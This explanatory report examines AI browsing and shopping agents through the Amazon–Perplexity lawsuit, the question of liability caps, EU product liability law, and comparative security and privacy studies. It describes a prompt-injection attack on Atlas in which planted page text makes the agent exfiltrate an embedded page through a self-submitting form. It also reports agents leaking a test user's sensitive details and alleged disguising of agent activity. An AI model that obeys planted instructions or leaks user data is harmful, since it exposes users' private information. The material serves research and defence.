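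In a letter to Perplexity on October 31, 2025, Amazon argued that shopping agents must "operate transparently" so that sites can monitor and restrict them (Amazon, 2025). It sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Comet's agent of disguising its activity as ordinary browsing and sending private account information to Perplexity's servers.

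On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. Users had given Perplexity's Comet agent permission to enter their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had refused, and Chesney thought that refusal was probably decisive. The law firm Jones Day says the ruling extends an earlier case, Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which a site could shut out another company's service even though the site's users had agreed to it. The ban never took effect because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

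#### Who "accesses" Amazon

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet handles a request, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out step by step:

1. The browser on the user's computer asks Amazon's server for a page and displays it.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions, such as what to click.
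4. The agent carries them out in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges rejected Amazon's argument that Perplexity should still be responsible because its servers tell the agent what to do. The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, which they took to mean a person. They reasoned that the agent, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user is the one accessing Amazon. The California claim was likely to fail for the same reason.

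The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. The anti-hacking act carries criminal penalties, and the judges worried that Amazon's reading could make Comet's users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

The Ninth Circuit judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm fairly weak, according to the law firm Cooley in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*. Amazon had argued that the Comet agent might not choose the best product or price, and its security concerns did not convince the judges. Amazon had reason to worry, because researchers had repeatedly shown that web pages could hijack Comet. But an injunction requires proof of harm that money can't repair, and a weakness in Comet doesn't by itself prove that Amazon will suffer such harm.

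#### What each company stood to gain

Perplexity said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). An agent that goes straight to the right product doesn't look at sponsored listings or buy on impulse. According to PPC Land, Amazon was also building its own AI shopping tools, including a chatbot called Rufus and a feature that buys from other shops' websites. These tools competed with the Perplexity agent that Amazon wanted off its site.

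Amazon says an agent should work openly and let businesses refuse to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It denied that advertising was its main concern and said Comet made shopping and customer service worse, though both concerns could have been real. A shop that has to handle the returns when an agent buys badly has good reason to want to know which orders agents placed. But Amazon was talking to possible agent partners at the time, so it was willing to accept agents on terms it had negotiated.

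Perplexity's interests were just as commercial. Comet is much less useful if it can't shop at the largest American online store, and an agent that identifies itself is easy to block or charge for access. Perplexity also had supporters with less money at stake. The digital rights group EFF told the court that users, not Perplexity, operate Comet, and it says large companies too often use the anti-hacking law to bully developers of helpful tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports journalists and researchers who collect data from online platforms, welcomed the ruling "whatever you think of Perplexity or AI".

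#### The limits of the ruling

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of wrongful harm, and whether a company with more control over its agent might itself count as accessing a site. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they also did not decide whether Comet's access was authorized or whether Amazon had lost the $5,000 that the statute requires.

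Agents that run on their makers' computers may get less protection from this reasoning. OpenAI's cloud browser and Muse's virtual machines connect to websites directly rather than through the user's computer, which Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid. That advice makes legal sense but may not be good for security, because a hijacked agent can usually reach more accounts in the user's everyday browser than in a separate one. The ruling therefore gives makers a small incentive to choose the riskier design.

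#### Where the case stands

On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court on September 21. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers do contact its own, it may be able to revive the hacking claim.

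Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent broke the conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon also said that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that the agent can't see passwords.

### Whether users now bear all the liability

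The Ninth Circuit decided who "accesses" Amazon under an anti-hacking law, not who pays for an agent's mistakes. Even if the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user isn't necessarily responsible for everything the agent does there. Similarly, a person who uses an electric drill is the one drilling the hole, but if bad wiring sets the drill on fire, the manufacturer may still be liable even though the drill is a tool.

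The same reasoning can make a business responsible for software it uses itself. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Older American cases don't settle the question for agents either. In a comment on McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software, but Ticketmaster still won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman thinks courts may examine how much a maker helps its users and treat it as responsible once it crosses some line, though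 where that line falls is still unclear.

Users have some new reason to worry because the judges said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. Amazon could close the account of someone who keeps sending an agent there, or in theory sue them for breach of contract. It has little to gain from suing customers over purchases, so it seems more likely to block agents and close accounts. Someone whose account is closed could still lose years of digital purchases.

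The ruling changes little for the owner of the $1,400 ticket. The airline could already hold them to the purchase, and the maker's contract already capped their claim.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. Both rules would help users of agents, since the maker often holds the only full record of what the agent did.

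The directive also prevents makers from limiting this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would have no effect. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Purely financial loss and invasions of privacy should not trigger liability by themselves, according to the recitals, which explain the directive's aims.

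The user with the wrong ticket therefore gets nothing from it, and neither does someone whose agent sends their inbox to a thief. A person whose agent deletes the only copies of their family photos might have a claim under it if they can put a value on the loss, but it doesn't cover the most likely ways for a shopping agent to cause harm.

For the losses it does cover, the directive is fairly strict about security. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and makers can be liable for failing to provide security updates. A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This would be hard to show for prompt injection, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published warnings about it. A better defense would be that, after so many warnings, no one is entitled to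 expect an agent to be completely safe.

Free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity is exempt. The exemption probably covers the volunteers behind OpenClaw, but it does not cover a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product.

Meta released Muse in the EU two days before the directive's cutoff. The timing may well be a coincidence, and the benefit to Meta is doubtful. Agents change often, and a substantial modification after the cutoff can count as placing a new product on the market. The directive also excludes most of the losses that Muse is likely to cause.

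Europeans have other ways to recover the price of a ticket. EU law on unfair contract terms can invalidate a cap on liability, and digital services must work as their sellers describe. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The argument over caps

The makers' best argument for caps is that a cheap subscription can't insure expensive purchases. Suppose an agent makes ten purchases a month for each subscriber, and one in 1,000 causes a loss of $200 that nobody can recover. Covering those losses would cost the maker

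10 × 0.001 × $200 = $2

per subscriber each month, or a tenth of a $20 subscription. If one purchase in 100 goes wrong, the cost rises to $20, and nothing remains to pay for the service. Subscribers who never let their agents buy anything would also be paying for the mistakes of those who do.

Makers can also argue that much of the risk is outside their control. Users choose which accounts to connect and whether to skip confirmation prompts, and some give vague instructions. If the maker refunded every purchase that a user called a mistake, some people would use the agent to try out clothes or claim that it had misunderstood them. A startup would also be less likely than Google to survive unlimited liability, which could leave people with fewer agents to choose from.

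These are good reasons for some limit, but not for one as low as $100. The maker can measure how often its agent gets dates wrong and can require confirmation for expensive purchases, while the user sees only their own few transactions. A maker that paid for more of the errors would have more reason to fix them, as Anderson found with banks and disputed withdrawals. The current caps also apply regardless of cause, so a company pays no more for leaving out an easy safeguard than for failing to solve prompt injection.

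Credit cards are an encouraging precedent. Congress limited cardholders' liability for unauthorized use to $50 in the early 1970s, when the industry was still young. Card companies survived and invested in detecting fraud, and many now waive even the $50. But they collect a fee on every purchase, which helps cover the losses, while an agent's maker may earn only the subscription. If makers start collecting purchase fees, they will find it harder to argue that they can't afford to cover bad purchases.

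A narrower promise would avoid most of the makers' objections. A company could refund a purchase, up to perhaps $2,000, if its own log shows that the agent bought something outside the user's written instructions or didn't ask for a confirmation it had promised. The user with the wrong ticket would get a refund because the request gave the date, but users who gave vague instructions or changed their minds would not. Customers could also treat the promise as evidence of quality, which they can't judge for themselves, because a maker with an error-prone agent would lose money by copying it.

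## Studies that compare many agent products

Several research teams have compared agents from different companies. The differences they measured seem to depend more on how much an agent can do and how carefully its maker built it than on how the maker earns money. If the source of a company's income determined how safe its agent is, agents from companies with similar income sources should have similar weaknesses, but none of the teams set out to test this.

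### Seven browsers and the animals Alice likes

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026, using small test pages on two web domains. One page said that Alice liked cats and embedded a page from the other domain that said she liked horses. The researchers then asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary that the same-origin policy is supposed to protect. Other pages tested open tabs, hidden text and password fields. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so the researchers counted one success as a yes and repeated failed attempts at least three times.

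The agents in Chrome, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas's agent mode all read the embedded page. Those in Brave, Edge and Firefox didn't, and neither did Atlas with agent mode off. Firefox was designed to give the model only the text of the outer page when the user clicked "Summarize page", so no planted sentence could make the model read more. Edge's Copilot, however, was the only assistant that freely read several tabs from different sites.

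An attacker also needs a way to send the data out, and the four agents that read the embedded page could also type into web pages. In the working attack on Atlas, a planted instruction told the agent to include the embedded page in any summary and to enter the summary in a form that submitted itself. The attack also worked in reverse, so an embedded page could be used to steal data from the page around it.

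The other three agents refused to follow simple instructions planted on a page. This is only weak evidence that they were safer than Atlas, because the researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated attacks. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page, and both it and Atlas could read passwords displayed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against Claude for Chrome. However, they tested it with a setting that let it act without asking, and they tested Atlas while it was signed in to the user's accounts. Many people would use more cautious settings.

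Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the researchers thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and Mozilla did not respond. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, but the University of Washington later said Perplexity had also declined the report. Requiring a full attack is a sensible way to sort bug reports, but it is less suitable for a design weakness, because the weakness remains after a company blocks any one attack.

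Microsoft partly funded the research through gifts, and its browser was one of the safer ones tested. The test pages are public, so other researchers can check the result.

The browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, partly by definition, since an agent that can't read across sites or type into a page can't carry out this kind of theft. The university says there is no clear way to fix the problems while keeping the browsers' capabilities. But *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* describes a guard that enforced a same-origin policy in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, while preserving its usefulness and slowing it only slightly. The paper also found that agents often moved data between sites even when nobody was attacking them. If the guard works as well in commercial products, their makers will have a weaker excuse for leaving agents unrestricted.

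### Eight agents shopping for shoes

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, applied 15 measurements to eight agents. To isolate the risks that agents add to ordinary web use, they counted a problem only if a person using the underlying browser directly would not have had it.

In several tests, the researchers asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes in an invented shop. Some pages first displayed a request, such as one for cookie consent or the user's email address. The researchers had already given the agents personal details about an imaginary user, Sarah of Madison, Wisconsin, in places such as earlier messages and a Gmail account, so they could see which agents gave those details to the shop.

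They found 30 problems in total:

| Agent | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Director (Browserbase) | 7 |
| Browser Use | 5 |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 4 |
| Claude Computer Use (Anthropic) | 4 |
| Nova Act (Amazon) | 4 |
| Claude for Chrome (Anthropic) | 2 |
| Comet (Perplexity) | 2 |
| Project Mariner (Google) | 2 |

The totals give every problem the same weight, regardless of severity. Seven of the 30 problems were that an agent could run only on a model hosted on someone else's servers, which is normal for consumer agents. At the other extreme, Director and Claude Computer Use gave Sarah's login details, race and sexual orientation to the shoe shop, even on pages that showed the price without requiring them. Director also disclosed her credit card number. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and zip code, and only when the shop required them to show the price.

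Comet's low total doesn't fit well with the idea that Perplexity's plan to sell ads made it careless about privacy. Comet blocked many trackers and removed cookie banners, while ChatGPT Agent and Nova Act accepted all cookies in at least one test. But nearly all the tests measured what websites could do to users or learn about them. The study noted that Comet used a model on remote servers but did not examine the data Perplexity collected there, which an advertising plan would need. A browser can score well on these tests and still send its maker every address the user visits, as the lawsuit over Comet's history setting alleges.

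Six of the eight agents showed no warning when sent to a test page on Google's list of dangerous sites. This may be the most useful result for judging commercial pressure. Chrome already has these warnings, and Anthropic's two agents passed because they inherited warnings from the browsers they ran in. The other six agents lacked a protection that already existed, which is much harder to excuse than failing to stop prompt injection.

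Ukani and colleagues suspect that many such problems arise because developers who know a lot about AI modify browsers without understanding them. That explanation is plausible for a startup but less so for Google, which maintains the list and whose Project Mariner also lacked the warning. Mariner was a research prototype, though, so Google may have put less work into protecting its users. Perplexity fixed the problem in Comet within six weeks of the report. Google gave it the second-highest priority, Amazon paid a reward, and OpenAI dismissed it. OpenAI may have had some reason to be less worried, since its agent didn't click the dangerous link in a related test.

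### Ten assistants in the Chrome store

The UC Davis audit covered ten assistants installed as Chrome extensions, with between 30,000 and 4 million installations each. The researchers tested every assistant on 20 websites. Half the sites were public, such as news and shopping sites, and half were private, such as email and a university health portal. On each site, they asked the assistant for a summary and then asked a follow-up question, while a program recorded what the extension sent.

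Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites, although its Chrome store listing said it did not collect or sell user data. Harpa and MaxAI also sent page addresses to Mixpanel, an analytics company. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, which could help its developer target ads based on those questions. The recorded traffic can't show whether any of the developers targeted ads this way.

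The researchers also tested whether assistants built profiles of their users. They posed as a rich man from Southern California, born in 1989, who loved horse sports. After revealing these facts through searches or by visiting related web pages, they asked yes-or-no questions such as "Am I rich?" Six assistants answered all five questions correctly after the searches. Four of them, Sider, Monica, ChatGPT for Google and Copilot (a small extension, not Microsoft's product), still did so in a new browser tab, so they had apparently kept the information beyond the original chat. The assistants picked up much less from the web page visits. Sider and Monica also answered "yes" to two of the questions when the researchers had told them nothing, so some of the correct answers may have been guesses.

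Perplexity's extension, which the researchers judged the most private, showed no strong signs of profiling, even though Perplexity was selling ads on its search engine at the time. This is another result that doesn't fit a simple link between advertising and data collection. The researchers bought subscriptions to some of the other extensions but didn't group the ten by revenue model, so the audit can't show whether assistants with paying users collected less.

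### What companies publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* compares what companies had disclosed about 30 agents, including products for businesses, as of December 31, 2025. It relies on public information and correspondence with the companies. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23.

Only four agents had a safety report written specifically for them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other companies often rely on reports about the underlying model, but a model that behaves well in a chat may behave differently with tools and memory. Companies had published task performance scores for nine agents, many of which lacked safety results. Companies evidently find it easier or more useful to publish performance results than safety results.

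The index checked each agent for eight kinds of safety information. This information was missing in 66% of cases for agents sold to businesses, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. The result for business agents is surprising, because business customers have more power to demand such information. But they may receive it privately, and companies that sell to them often publish data security certificates instead. The big AI developers reported the most, whether they earned their money mainly from subscriptions, like OpenAI, or from advertising, like Google. Company size seems to predict disclosure better than revenue model does, perhaps because large companies have more staff to write reports and more to lose from a scandal.

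An agent may have been tested even if no results were published. For example, the index couldn't include Trail of Bits' audit of Comet because the audit was still unpublished. Publishing results can still help customers choose, as it did when Anthropic released attack rates for Claude for Chrome.

Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025). All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Their main businesses range from online shopping to advertising and office software, so differences in revenue can't explain a default they all chose. All six also wanted better models, and chats are useful for training them. This commercial incentive could explain the default, but comparing the six companies can't detect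 its effect because they all share it.

### Comparing an agent's data flows with its privacy policy

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, describe a tool that monitors whether an agent follows its maker's privacy policy. It works in four steps:

1. Several language models read the policy separately and list the types of data it covers. For each type, they record when the company may collect it, what the company may use it for, who else may receive it and how long the company may keep it. AudAgent combines their answers by majority vote.
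2. While the agent works, a program on the user's computer scans the data passing between the user, the agent and outside services for personal details.
3. AudAgent matches each detail to the policy's broader terms, such as a phone number to "contact information", and checks whether the policy allows what the agent is doing with it.
4. It displays the data flows on the screen and alerts the user to possible violations.

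Suppose a policy allows an agent to share contact information only with the company's hosting provider. If the agent sends the user's phone number to a restaurant-review service, AudAgent should flag the disclosure, even if the user would not have noticed it.

The tests showed that many policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as social security numbers. Agents running on models including Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to handle such data through outside tools, so AudAgent blocked them from doing so even where the policy didn't prohibit it. A company with a vague policy can easily comply with it and still expose its users, so counting violations could make the company with the vaguest policy look best.

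Zheng and colleagues tested agents built with developer tools such as Microsoft's AutoGen, not the consumer products in the table below. AudAgent also requires the program that controls the agent to run on the user's device, so it is hard to use with an agent like Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud. Even where AudAgent works, it can't verify how long a company keeps the data it receives.

### Revenue, permissions and findings

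The table below lists the University of Washington's results alongside each maker's main source of income in early 2026. The last column gives the counts from Ukani and colleagues for the two products that their study also covers.

| Product | Maker's main income | Paid plan needed for the tests | Agent could read an embedded page from another site | Agent could type into pages | Cross-site theft | Privacy problems |
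|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | Advertising and subscriptions | No | No | No | Conditions not found | Not tested |
| Edge with Copilot | Business software and cloud services | No | No | No | Conditions not found | Not tested |
| Firefox AI Mode | Payments from search engines | No | No | No | Conditions not found | Not tested |
| Chrome with Gemini | Advertising | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditions found | Not tested |
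| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Subscriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Working attack | Not tested |
| Claude for Chrome | Business customers and subscriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditions found | 2 |
| Comet | Subscriptions | Yes | Yes | Yes, except passwords | Conditions found | 2 |

The researchers had to subscribe to test the four products that had the conditions for theft, but not to test the other three. If paid plans and risk were unrelated, seven products would divide this neatly only once in 35 times. Advertising doesn't separate the riskier products from the safer ones, since Google and Brave fall in different groups and both depend on it.

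The link between paid plans and security risks emerged only after the results were in, and anyone who compares enough characteristics will eventually find one that fits. It could also arise even if every maker cared equally about security. An agent that can carry out tasks costs more to run than one that only summarizes pages, so companies are more likely to charge for it. It also needs more access, which creates more security risks.

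### Why the comparison can't establish cause

Seven products are too few to separate these explanations. If 60% of agents from advertising-funded companies lacked some easy safeguard, compared with 30% of agents from subscription-funded companies, researchers would need about 42 agents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Only 30 agents met the AI Agent Index's criteria, and five of them were browser agents.

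Assigning each company to one group is also hard. Google earns most of its money from ads but sells its browser agent through subscriptions. Perplexity was dropping ads in early 2026. OpenAI began testing them on February 9, around the time the University of Washington team finished its experiments.

The products change just as quickly. Chrome's agent couldn't type into pages until Google released auto browse, partway through the experiments. In September 2025, the version of Chrome's underlying software in Director was 16 major versions out of date, but its maker had updated it by mid-November. OpenAI has since closed Atlas. Researchers who had tested a month earlier or later might have ranked the same products differently.

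Differences within a single company are another reason to doubt that revenue explains the results. OpenAI's Atlas read embedded pages from other sites with agent mode on but not with it off. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use had four privacy problems, while its Claude for Chrome had two. Each company's income was the same in both cases, so something else must account for the differences, most likely the agents' different designs and abilities.

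### What a stronger study would measure

Researchers could learn more by following the same agents through a change in how their makers earn money. For example, if Meta began charging shops a fee on purchases Muse makes, researchers could count the confirmation prompts per purchase for several months before and after, both for Muse and for agents whose makers had not changed their fees. If Muse went from two prompts to one while the other agents stayed at two, the fee would be a plausible cause. If every agent dropped a prompt at about the same time, better models or user complaints would be more likely explanations.

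A study should also distinguish the access an agent needs from the access it takes. Researchers could give every agent the same tasks on test accounts, then record how many it completed and what it read, stored and sent. If two agents book a hotel equally well, but one reads only the invitation while the other reads the whole inbox, the extra reading wasn't necessary for the task. Comparing agents with similar success rates would also avoid rating a browser like Firefox highly merely because its assistant does very little.

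Easy safeguards would be the fairest to compare, because any maker can warn about known phishing sites, turn off training on user data by default or ask before sharing a home address. Researchers should write down their predictions in advance and test new accounts with default settings. They should also test free and paid plans separately and repeat the tests about once a month, recording the version each time.

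Outside tests can't show why a company chose a particular default. Companies often test different designs on groups of users, and the records of those experiments could show why a company removed a confirmation prompt. Researchers could see those records only if the company shared them or a court or regulator forced it to.
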